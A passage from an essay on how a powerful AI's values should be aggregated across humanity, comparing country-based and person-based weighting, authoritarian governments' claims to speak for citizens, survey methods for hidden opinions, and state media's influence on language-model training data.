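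This advantage disappears if each national median varies mainly with something the country's people share, because a larger population does not average that out. If the medians vary by similar amounts in large and small countries, f(M) is about the same for all of them and the egalitarian weight is simply n.

In 2005, Maaser and Napel concluded from simulations with 10 million draws for each set of weights that the square-root rule was more robust than earlier work had suggested. But in the journal version of their later paper with Kurz, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), they call the square-root result "fragile", because differences between countries quickly favour plain proportionality.

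### Which case the world is in

We can work out how large those differences need to be. Suppose that people's views follow a normal distribution around their country's average, and that the national averages follow a normal distribution too. Then, approximately,

variance of a national median = B + (π/2) × W / n

where B is the variance between countries and W is the variance among people within a country. The second term is the noise that comes from having only n people, and it produces the square-root rule. The first term produces the linear one.

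If a tenth of all variation lies between countries (B = 0.1 and W = 0.9), the two terms are equal when n = (π/2) × 0.9 / 0.1, which is about 14. The first term is larger in any country with more than 14 people. Even in Tuvalu, it is more than 600 times the second, and f(M) differs between Tuvalu and India by less than 0.1%.

This result doesn't depend much on the assumption that a tenth of the variation is between countries. If only 1% were, the two terms would be equal for a country of 156 people. For the second term to matter as much as the first even in Tuvalu, the share between countries would have to be below 0.02%. For a UN member of average size, it would have to be about 4 parts in 100 million. So under the model's assumptions, if states must take bloc positions, weights proportional to population are the egalitarian ones for any real state.

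The per-person weights calculated earlier then approximate each person's influence. A Tuvaluan's chance of determining the outcome would be about 400 times an Indian's under the square-root rule and about 157,000 times under the equal-state rule.

Several of the assumptions deserve some suspicion:

- **Size and national bias.** The calculation gives every country the same B, whatever its population. But a huge country may contain many regions and religions whose biases partly cancel out. If the bias shrinks as population grows, Kirsch finds that the best exponent can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1, and he cites statistical work by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi that suggests this may happen. If the typical bias fell by 7% with each doubling of population, for example, the exponent would be about 0.9. India would then have 3.7 times the weight of the United States, compared with 4.2 times under the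 population-scaled rule.
- **Independent countries.** The model lets each country's bias vary separately, although neighbours and allies often lean the same way. Kirsch and Langner examine the extreme case, in which one bias affects everybody. Almost every country then votes the same way, and it hardly matters how the weights are distributed. Weights matter on questions where countries disagree.
- **No very large states.** The result for w × f(M) assumes that each state has only a small part of the weight. India and China would each have over 17%, so their power might not match their weight. Kurz and colleagues suggest setting the weights so that voting power itself is proportional to population. They measure power by the Shapley value, which imagines states joining a coalition in random order and asks how often each one completes the majority.
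- **Simple majorities.** CEV would need broader agreement than a majority before the AI acted. The square-root result doesn't extend to larger majorities. The linear one does, if we use the Shapley value and differences between countries are large enough.

Kurz and colleagues decline to recommend particular weights for the EU. They say there might be moral reasons to write a long-lasting constitution as if countries did not differ, but they think anyone who does so needs a special justification. They also say the weights could vary by subject. Square-root weights might suit competition policy, where differences between countries could be small, and linear weights might suit fisheries, where some countries are landlocked and others are islands. Such variation seems hard to apply to an AI that would deal with every subject at once. The square root would also be right for very few subjects,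 given the arithmetic above.

### What the best weights can't restore

In the first example, the population-scaled rule with bloc positions chose A against the wishes of 65% of the people. The rule is still egalitarian in the sense that Kurz and colleagues use, because they compare people's chances before anyone knows the question or the answers, but its result on a particular question can be badly wrong.

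We can estimate the size of this error with Kirsch and Langner's formulas. Suppose countries are independent and every level of national support, from nobody to everybody, is equally likely. Even with the best fixed weights, the typical gap between the states' result and the popular vote is half the typical margin in the popular vote, with both measured as root mean squares. Larger populations don't reduce this gap per voter, whereas it would shrink toward zero if each voter decided by tossing a coin.

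The model's equality also means little to a permanent minority. It gives everyone a 1/n chance of being their country's median voter because it treats each person's view as a fresh random draw. But someone who wants to live without AI, in a country where 92% disagree, will probably keep that view, and so will probably never be the median voter or part of the majority on that question.

### How much values differ between countries

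The first stage loses more when people within a country disagree more. Researchers have measured this disagreement in several ways, and nearly all the results show more variation within countries than between them.

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) draws on a survey of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries and two surveys with representative samples, one of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and the other of 84,887 people in 62 countries. People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity values looked as if they might be part of a culture shared within each country. Where people agree this widely, all the rules for combining values would give much the same result, so the choice among them matters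 less than a list of cultural differences might suggest.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of four work-related values, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power, from 32 countries and regions. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variation. But each data point is the average of a sample, which hides differences among the individuals in it, so the figure for individuals is probably lower. The paper cites estimates of 1% to 7% from a reanalysis of individual survey answers that the psychologist Geert Hofstede had collected, and Hofstede himself reported 4.2%. Those figures may be too low, since careless or random answers add to the variation within countries.

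Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, analysed answers to hundreds of questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in 76 countries. They found that only 1% to 2% of the variation within a country lies between its ethnic groups. The share between countries was about five times as large, or roughly 5% to 10%, so a tenth is a reasonable round figure, though perhaps slightly high.

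The ethnic figures are relevant to Pogge's question about whether the Kurds and the Sami are peoples. Giving every ethnic group its own bloc position might be fairer to the Kurds, who would no longer have to rely on the states they live in. But it would recover very little of what bloc positions lose, because ethnic groups are nearly as divided internally as countries are. Even so, a small average difference between groups can matter a great deal. Desmet and colleagues also find that civil war is more likely where ethnic and cultural divisions coincide more closely.

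National differences are larger on some subjects. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"* (Saucier et al., 2015) compared answers from 8,883 people, nearly all students, in 33 countries on almost 50 variables. The largest differences were in religion, everyday norms, family roles and attitudes to one's own ethnic group or nation, rather than in the general values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. Published estimates of national differences in particular aspects of life reach 36%.

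The gaps between countries may also be growing. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared national averages on 40 questions that the World Values Survey has repeated over the decades. They found that countries have moved apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries have diverged from much of the rest of the world.

People would care a great deal about what a powerful AI did on religion, family and tolerance, so the figure of a tenth may understate the differences that matter most. This strengthens the case for linear weights over square-root ones, but it gives little support to bloc positions. Even when differences between countries account for 36% of the variation, almost two-thirds is among people who live in the same country.

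Suppose one country's average is one standard deviation above the typical national average and another's is one standard deviation below. If a tenth of the variation lies between countries, a person picked at random from the lower country will score higher than a person picked at random from the other about 32% of the time. A state that reports only its average leaves such people out.

These surveys record what people say they value now, so we can't tell from them whether extrapolated volitions would differ more or less between countries. They might differ less if many national differences come from what people have had a chance to learn, or more if reflection led people deeper into their own traditions.

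### Countries and persons in alignment data

Developers who collect preferences for language models already have to choose between sampling by country and pooling individuals. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled by country in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed about 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy, and found that people's preferences varied more than the responses of 21 language models. They also released Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators from the five countries. OpenAI pooled individuals in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible model responses and compared their views with its model specification.

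Sampling by country gives researchers enough people to describe each country well, but it doesn't determine how much each country should count. If the five countries supplied equal numbers of answers and a developer gave every answer the same weight in training, an Italian would have about 25 times as much weight as an Indian. Pooling individuals doesn't guarantee equal weight either, since some people are much easier to recruit than others. In both cases, a developer who keeps each person's answers and country can reweight them by population later. A developer with only one answer per country couldn't recover the 8%.

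## Authoritarian governments that claim to speak for their citizens

Anyone who collects values country by country has to decide whom to ask in each one. An authoritarian government has reasons to misreport what its people value and can punish those who contradict it, yet governments are the obvious choice because they already speak for their countries in diplomacy. The power this gives an authoritarian government depends on how its country's values are incorporated into the AI and how much weight they are given.

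### Four ways for a country's values to reach an AI

The simplest way to include a country in an AI's values is for its government to write down what the country wants and for the AI to give that document the weight assigned to the country. An authoritarian government controls the whole document, so it can leave out its critics' views and exaggerate its own demands to have something to concede later.

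An AI could instead work out the extrapolated volition of the rulers, so they would gain nothing by bluffing about what they want. Extrapolation might also improve what they want. Fred, a character in Yudkowsky's example, hopes to outgrow his hatred, and a ruler who jails opponents because he fears what they would do to him might stop wanting to if he were safe. But he might also like ruling, and reflection need not change that. If 25 people run China, each would have the weight of 57 million people under the population-scaled rule.

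The report could also come from a body of citizens, either elected or chosen by lot. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually include between 63 and 97 members of a group that makes up 8% of the population, so it could divide the country's weight in roughly the same proportions as the population. A regime's influence then depends on practical matters such as who approves the candidates, who keeps the register used to draw names, and whether the police can reach the members' families.

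Finally, the AI could extrapolate each citizen's own volition. CEV would do this, and a rule that counts states could too, by dividing each state's weight among its citizens' volitions. The AI would then not rely on officials to report what citizens want, but the regime would still have shaped those citizens through schools and censorship. Extrapolation should undo some of that influence, because it is based on what people would want after hearing the arguments the regime censored, though nobody knows how much would remain.

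The table sets out what a regime controls in each case, with China as the example.

| How values reach the AI | Equal-state rule | Population-scaled rule | Person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's declared position | All of the state's 0.52% | All of the state's 17.1% | Nothing, unless the AI's developers take its word for what each citizen wants |
| Rulers' extrapolated volition | 0.52% goes to the rulers' considered values, which they can't misreport | 17.1% goes to those values | Each ruler has one person's weight |
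| Elected or sampled body | As much of the 0.52% as it can sway by picking or frightening members | As much of the 17.1% as it can sway in the same way | Nothing directly, but it can distort what the body tells the AI about other citizens |
| Each citizen's extrapolated volition | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

A regime usually loses more influence from a move down the table than from a change in the weights. China's government would lose most of its influence if states had equal weights instead of weights scaled by population, but Eritrea's would gain. Both governments would lose influence if the AI extrapolated each citizen's volition.

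A regime could change its country's contribution to the AI's values by changing who its citizens are. If it drives out a dissenting minority, the country keeps its full weight under the equal-state rule, whereas under the person rule the exiles take their weight with them.

### How much weight these governments would have

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. It calls a country a closed autocracy if the country has no real multiparty elections for its national government. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but speech and association are too restricted, or the elections too unfair, for voters to have a genuine choice. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of humanity,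 live in the autocracies.

If each government reports its country's values as a single position, authoritarian governments have 51% of the weight (92 of 179 states) under the equal-state rule and 74% under the population-scaled rule. Under the person rule they have no direct weight, because each official counts as one person.

| Governments included | Number | Share, equal-state rule | Share, population-scaled rule |
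|---|---|---|---|
| All autocracies | 92 | 51% | 74% |
| All autocracies except India | 91 | 51% | 56% |
| Closed autocracies only | 35 | 20% | 28% |

India matters so much because it has 18% of the world's people. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, a rating the Indian government rejects. Those who agree with the government can point to the 2024 election, in which the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority and had to govern with allies. V-Dem does not treat India as a borderline case, but it has doubts about 21 other countries, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, or 47% to 59% of its list. If India and two of the doubtful autocracies, Indonesia and Mexico, were counted as democracies, the population-scaled share would fall to about 51%.

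The equal-state figure leaves out about twenty of the smallest UN members, such as Tuvalu, because V-Dem does not rate them. Most of these states hold free elections, so authoritarian governments would probably have slightly less than half the weight if all 193 members counted equally.

Population-scaled weights favour these governments because autocracies tend to be larger, with about 65 million people on average compared with 25 million for democracies. V-Dem also has to choose between countries and people as units when it averages its democracy scores. The world's level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995 if every country counts equally, and to where it was in 1978 if countries are weighted by population. Nord and colleagues give more attention to the second measure because they do not think that gains in small countries make up for losses in large ones. That is a good reason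 to count by population when measuring how free people are, but it does not justify giving the weight to the governments that made them less free.

The 92 governments counted in these shares are not a coalition. India, Pakistan and China disagree about a great deal, and few of the 92 would want to live under the others' values. But many of them share some interests. They might agree, for instance, that an AI should never help people organise against their government or read what it has banned. If the AI needs broad agreement before it acts, as in CEV, they could block both kinds of help with much less than half the weight.

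### The three-fifths clause

The population-scaled rule gives a government weight for every resident, including those it has imprisoned for criticising it. The US Constitution of 1787 had a similar rule. It allotted seats in the House of Representatives by each state's population, counting all of its free people and three-fifths of its enslaved people. Enslaved people could not vote, so free men in the same states, including slaveholders, elected the extra representatives.

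At the convention, the delegates who wanted to count enslaved people in full were mostly from the slave states, and those who wanted to leave them out were mostly northern, though people often read the clause as a statement that an enslaved person was worth three-fifths of a free one. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania complained that a Georgian who went to Africa and enslaved people would gain votes by it, at the expense of a Pennsylvanian who was horrified by the practice.

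The 1790 census shows how much the three-fifths clause affected southern states' representation in Congress. Virginia had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 enslaved people, while Pennsylvania had about 431,000 free people. Congress gave out one House seat for every 33,000 people, counting each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person, so Virginia got 19 seats and Pennsylvania got 13. Maryland, Virginia, the Carolinas, Georgia and Kentucky together got 47 of the 105 seats. At the same ratio, they would have had 33 if Congress had ignored enslaved people and 53 if it had counted them in full.

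When the three-fifths clause counted enslaved people for representation, a higher count gave their owners more influence and gave them none. The population-scaled rule has the same defect if an authoritarian government reports the country's values, even though counting everyone in full sounds fairer than counting three-fifths. The more people the government silences, the more of its weight comes from people who can't direct how it is used.

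The comparison is imperfect because slaveholders' interests were directly opposed to those of the people they enslaved, whereas citizens of an autocracy may agree with their government about religion, family or economic growth. If the regime reported what most of its people want, the weight would do them some good. But that would depend on the regime's goodwill, and outsiders could not easily check whether the report was accurate.

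The northern delegates' answer was not a good one either. Leaving enslaved people out of the count would have taken seats from slaveholders without giving the enslaved the freedom or the vote they lacked. Cutting an autocracy's weight would likewise take influence from its rulers without giving its citizens freedom or a vote.

### How the UN decides who speaks for a state

Every year each UN member sends the General Assembly a letter that names its representatives. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister must issue the letter. A nine-member Credentials Committee examines the letters and reports to the Assembly.

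The UN's review of its members' credentials is almost always a formality. According to the UN's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024), the committee accepted the credentials of 190 members without a vote in November 2024. They included North Korea and Eritrea, which are near the bottom of V-Dem's democracy ranking, and Niger and Burkina Faso, where soldiers had seized power in 2023 and 2022, respectively. The report does not discuss how any government came to office.

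The UN Credentials Committee has to choose only when two parties claim the same seat. In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, and the country's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, sided with the civilian government. That August the Taliban took over Afghanistan, whose mission in New York stayed loyal to the fallen republic. The new rulers of both countries asked for the seats. The committee put off its decision, and diplomats expected the delay to leave the sitting ambassadors in place (Euronews, 2021).

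The committee has kept postponing its decisions. The Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022) reports that in the second year it also deferred a dispute over Libya's seat. In 2024 it again had two letters for Myanmar, dated three days apart, one from the foreign ministry and one from the ambassador. It also had two for Afghanistan.

In September 2026 Myanmar's military-backed government repeated that Kyaw Moe Tun had no right to serve as Myanmar's UN envoy. It had dismissed him from the civil service on 27 February 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). But on 2 December the UN deferred the decision on who represents Myanmar for another year, so he keeps the seat in 2027. Radio Free Asia (2026) notes that this year's members of the credentials committee include China and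 Russia, which both back the military's government. The other members are the United States, Belgium, the Bahamas, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu.

In Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 civil society organisations welcome the ambassador's keeping Myanmar's UN seat, which they say preserves the true voice of the country's peoples. They argue that he represents the government voters chose in 2020, and that the army has no claim to the seat after the International Court of Justice found on 19 November that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.

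Afghanistan's position is weaker. Its UN mission was still issuing statements in early December, when it warned of terrorist groups and rising insecurity (Rahmati, *Afghanistan's UN Mission Calls for Inclusive Political Process*, 2026). But its representative, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, did not speak in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, the sixth year in a row without an Afghan address (Rahmati, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*, 2026).

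Myanmar and Afghanistan each had an ambassador who refused to leave, and enough governments preferred not to decide the matter. These cases don't show that the UN tests for democratic legitimacy, since Niger's military government has its seat. Postponing a decision also works for the Assembly because a seat there mainly gives a country a voice and a vote, and next year's committee can look again. But a state's share of an AI's values needs some content. If the drafters used the UN's list of envoys, Afghanistan's share would come from a man whose government no longer exists and whom no Afghan can remove. He might report Afghans' values, particularly those of women, better than the Taliban would, but the procedure wouldn't require him to.

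### Taiwan and people without a state

From 1949 to 1971 the government in Taipei held China's seat at the UN. By the end of that period it ruled about 15 million people and claimed to represent more than 800 million others on the mainland, whom it had not governed for two decades. The population-scaled rule would have given it voting weight for both groups. The Assembly then gave the seat to Beijing, which claimed to represent the people of Taiwan but did not govern them.

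Taiwan now has an elected government but no UN seat. If the signatories of an AI agreement start from the UN's list of members, they can leave the Taiwanese out or count them with China, which would raise China's weight slightly and let Beijing report Taiwanese values. If they admitted Taiwan as a state, it would have 0.52% of the weight under the equal-state rule and 0.28% under the population-scaled rule. Under the person rule, the Taiwanese have 0.28% whichever option the signatories choose.

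Stateless people have even less to rely on. International law defines them as people whom no state considers its nationals. The UN refugee agency counts about 4.4 million and believes the true number is much higher. Many are Rohingya, to whom Myanmar denies citizenship. About a million Rohingya now live as refugees in Bangladesh.

The position of the Rohingya under a state-based rule depends on how the rule counts population. If it counts residents, as the usual statistics do, Bangladesh gains weight from the Rohingya living there, whom it does not accept as members, much as Virginia did from enslaved people. If it counts only citizens, no state gains weight from them. If every state has equal weight, they make no difference to any state's weight. No government has to report what the Rohingya want under any of these rules. The same question arises for migrants, who make up nearly nine-tenths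 of the population of the United Arab Emirates.

A rule that counts persons already includes stateless people. They may still be hard to reach, since those who collect values often start from official registers, which omit people without papers.

### Whether to accept a government's claim

One serious reason to let even authoritarian governments speak for their countries is peace. A nuclear-armed government that expects a powerful AI to ignore it may use force to stop the project, and its citizens would be among the victims. Yudkowsky argues for including everybody so that people have no motive to fight over the AI. This argument seems to apply to governments too, since they have the armies.

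Another argument for accepting a government's claim to speak for its citizens is the principle of non-interference. The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Colonial powers often claimed to understand the true interests of the peoples they ruled better than local leaders did. If a developer in California announced that China's government does not speak for the Chinese, and that an AI has worked out what they really want, many people outside the West would be reminded of those colonial claims.

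There is also no neutral judge of which governments are authoritarian. V-Dem is careful, but its ratings rely on experts' judgments and leave it uncertain whether 21 countries are democracies or autocracies. If a rating decided who influenced a powerful AI, governments would pressure the raters. Counting whoever controls the territory avoids having to make this judgment.

These arguments are weaker than they look because reporting a people's values is different from signing an agreement. States normally deal with whoever controls a territory because only that government can keep the promises it makes. If a treaty forbids secret data centres, somebody has to inspect the buildings and arrest people, which is a good reason to want the Chinese government's signature. But the power to enforce a treaty is not evidence of what 1.41 billion people value, and an AI that learned their values from them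 would not need the government to carry anything out.

Non-interference is also a poor defence, because a regime that supplies part of an AI's values influences how the AI treats people in every other country, which goes well beyond being left alone. A regime that wants non-interference could ask for a guarantee that the AI will not overthrow it, without receiving any share of the AI's values. It is hard to say whether the people living under that regime should have to accept such a guarantee, because a powerful AI could keep a government in office for a very long time.

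Accepting official claims would also reward people for seizing power. Pogge has argued that other states make coups more attractive when they let whoever controls the capital sell a country's oil and borrow in its name. Influence over a powerful AI's values might be a much stronger incentive. A later government can repudiate a loan or leave a treaty, but it may be unable to change what an AI pursues. If the drafters consulted governments while a junta was in power, the junta could permanently fix its country's contribution, even if it lasted only three years.

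It is still unclear who could judge neutrally which governments are legitimate. Someone who refuses to take governments at their word has to find out what people value in another way, and surveys and elections in a dictatorship have well-known problems. But if nobody can judge legitimacy, that favors a rule that depends less on it. Under the person rule, Indians keep their 18% of the weight even if their government is misclassified.

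### Admitting only democracies

Forethought prefers that a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, govern the project whose board would have the final say on the AI's constitution, though it calls its conclusions weakly held. Limiting the board to democracies would probably limit whose values the constitution reflects.

It gives three reasons, the first of which is feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so pushing for one might lead the country to build the AI alone.

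The second is that including everyone may add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally would be left out in both cases, because they are animals, digital minds or people who do not exist yet.

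On this view, diversity grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of people. That may be roughly right for the chance that somebody in the group has thought of a given moral idea, but it has little bearing on whether the result is fair to the billions outside the group, who would have to live with it. The number of people is also a poor guide to diversity if they come from similar countries, especially if national values are diverging, as Jackson and Medvedev found.

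The third reason is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join an AI project, the figure was 31%. A defender of the person rule should not dismiss this large difference, because people's reported values can include a wish for a strongman. But 31% is not small, and the answers may reflect anger at a particular government more than a considered view. People's extrapolated volitions could be quite different. Firm protections against handing the AI to one person or group would address the danger more directly, and a coalition of democracies would need them anyway.

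The main problem with the remedy is how many people it excludes. The countries V-Dem classifies as democracies have 2.2 billion people, or 26% of humanity, and adding India brings this to about 44%. Most of those left out would be people who already have no say at home, and they would lose their say in the AI for that reason. The remedy resembles the northern delegates' position in the debate over the three-fifths clause, because it denies the regime any weight for the people it silences but gives those people no weight either.

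The coalition's membership would also be hard to keep stable. The number of democracies has fallen from 95 in 2016 to 87, and V-Dem finds that 44 countries are becoming less democratic, including the United Kingdom and Italy. A coalition limited to liberal democracies, which also have strong courts and legislatures that check the executive, would have 31 members and 7% of the world's people. It would exclude the United States, which V-Dem downgraded to an electoral democracy in 2025. *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, from the University of Gothenburg, reports that the country's score on V-Dem's main index fell by 24% in a year and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. A coalition without the United States would not achieve what Forethought wants from it, but one with a standard low enough to include the United States would have little ground for expelling members that became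 less democratic.

Excluded states would have reason to resist. Forethought expects that the prospect of a project becoming a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal its model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, though not much formal power. Benefits are easier to promise than credible assurances, because other countries know that a project with an AI powerful enough to frighten them could also break its promises to them.

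A less drastic version would keep authoritarian governments off the board but count their people's values equally with everyone else's. That answers the complaint about the six billion. It may not reassure their rulers, some of whom would feel more threatened by an AI that acted on their citizens' own values than by one that ignored those values.

### What elected governments leave out

Even a coalition of perfect democracies would have to decide whether its governments should report their people's values. In the United Kingdom's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons with 34% of the vote. Turnout was about 60%, so roughly one in five registered voters had chosen the party that formed the government. If that government stated a single position for the country, it would count for all 70 million residents, including children and foreign nationals who could not vote.

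Voters also choose governments mainly for reasons unrelated to an AI's values. Someone may back a party for its health policy while disliking its views on animals or religion, and few parties have told voters what they think a powerful AI should value.

Losing an election is tolerable partly because the losers can campaign, go to court and try again in a few years. This is a large difference between a democracy and an autocracy, and it makes an elected government's report of its citizens' views easier to correct if the AI's values stay open to revision. If the values can't be revised, the party in office at the time would have spoken for the country permanently. A democracy could avoid this by dividing its weight among its citizens' views instead of leaving the report to the cabinet, but few autocracies would do the same.

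## Finding out what people under authoritarian rule value

Under the person rule, an authoritarian government no longer reports its country's values, but it still influences what its citizens report. Suppose a pollster asks three citizens of a dictatorship whether an AI should help people read banned books, and all three say no. Lena would like the AI to help, but she fears the pollster works for the police. Marat thinks the books are foreign forgeries, because he heard it on state television and has never seen one. Olga has read several of them, but her school taught her that ordinary people shouldn't question their leaders, and she believes it.

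The pollster records the same answer from Lena, Marat and Olga. Lena needs a way to answer safely and Marat needs information, but it is less clear that Olga needs anything, or that anyone else is entitled to correct her.

### Opinions that people hide

Lena is doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is expressing a preference that isn't your real one because of social or political pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who hid their opposition made the regimes look popular, which gave others a reason to hide theirs.

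A list experiment is one way to ask people like Lena. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015. They randomly divided a representative sample into two groups. One group saw three politicians' names, and the other saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin's. People said how many they supported, but not which ones.

The average answer was 1.11 without Putin on the list and 1.92 with him. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should have supported the other three politicians about equally, so the extra 0.81 comes from Putin. His estimated support is therefore 81%, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. An interviewer can't tell whether a particular person supports Putin, unless that person supports everyone on the list or no one.

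A five-point gap could easily be chance, so in 2015 Putin's popularity looked mostly sincere. But when Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, his support as estimated from the lists was 9 to 23 points lower than in the direct answers. That looks like widespread fear, and Russia had become more repressive since 2015.

Another possible explanation is what Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation, in which people tend to undercount when a list is longer, whatever is on it. To check for this, they ran the same kind of experiment on Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising, and support for him fell too.

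| Person and date | Direct question | List experiment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

If Castro's gap measures the error in the method, we can subtract it from Putin's. For June 2022 that leaves about 7 points of hidden opposition. Frye and colleagues also tried lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", in place of politicians' names. With these lists, the gaps were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves no hidden opposition. They conclude that Putin is probably about as popular as the polls suggest, though they can't rule out some falsification.

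Lists and direct questions both put support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny at around 20% in early 2021, just after his arrest. If the lists undercounted his supporters as they seem to have undercounted Castro's, his actual support was higher than either method found.

The gaps are larger in China. Researchers ran two online surveys there in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people selected to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments gave an estimate of 65% to 70%. Over 85% agreed when asked directly that China's system of government is best, compared with an estimate of just over 50% from the list experiments. The list experiments also suggested that nearly 40% of people would stay away from protests out of fear. Among those who said directly that they would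 not protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason.

The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper bounds, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. But artificial deflation as large as in Russia could account for much of the gap. An earlier list experiment in China, in the face-to-face World Values Survey of 2012–13, found a gap of only 4 points, according to *Making the List*. That figure might be too low, because interviewers have seen people count the items on their fingers, which gives away their answers.

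A correction of anywhere from a few percentage points to about 30 therefore seems possible for China. Even the largest correction leaves roughly half of the respondents in favour of the system, which is evidence against expecting the person rule to give China's 17% of the weight to the government's opponents.

List experiments also have limits that matter more for an AI than for a study of presidents. With about 1,600 people, the 2015 estimate of Putin's support had a margin of error of around 10 points, compared with less than 2 for the direct question. An experiment of that size couldn't detect the 8% who want to live without AI. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 100 times as many people, or 160,000, for a single question. List experiments also protect people by keeping researchers from learning what any one of them thinks, but under the person rule each person's own values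 are supposed to count.

### State media in the text that models learn from

When people hide their opinions, they also mislead others about what the public thinks. In four surveys, Russians who received negative information about Putin's popularity became less supportive of him, and list experiments suggested that they had really changed their minds. So people may sincerely support a leader partly because they believe everyone else does.

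Instead of using surveys, developers might have an AI infer people's values from what they write. Billions of people have written something online, few of them in response to a survey, but a state that controls the media also controls much of what an AI would read.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence from Chinese newspapers into commercial models. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for documents that shared long passages with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They found 3.1 million such documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned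 political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still miss the other 88%. This is a particular problem for the person rule, which counts a propaganda official as one person. An article he scripts can appear on thousands of websites, and an AI that treated each document as somebody's opinion would give him the weight of thousands of people.

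Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, a model with public weights, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on the most scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

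They also put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the same as chance. Larger models showed a bigger difference, with figures of 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus when another language model did the judging.

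The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to those in power in the local language than in English. A later test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries found the same pattern, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*.

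The differences between languages may also arise because people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English do. Either cause would bias an AI that is meant to give neutral answers. But an AI that is meant to learn what Chinese people value should learn any real difference of opinion, and only the state's contribution is an error. The experiment with Llama 2 is the best evidence that the state contributes something, because scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese text. It doesn't measure how much of the difference in commercial models comes from the state. These studies also didn't test models' estimates of what a population values, though it would be surprising if the same text had no effect on them.

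Censorship adds to the problem because it removes text from which an AI could learn that people disagree. If Lena never writes down what she thinks, filtering can't recover it.

### Rules that require official values

A government can also tell AI companies directly what their models should say. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or that harms the country's image.

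A technical standard from 2024 turned this into tests. Companies must check what their models generate with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set, but no more than 5% of those in another, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply just by making its model avoid politics. It would have trouble releasing a model in China that honestly reported what Chinese people value if many of them wanted another system of government.

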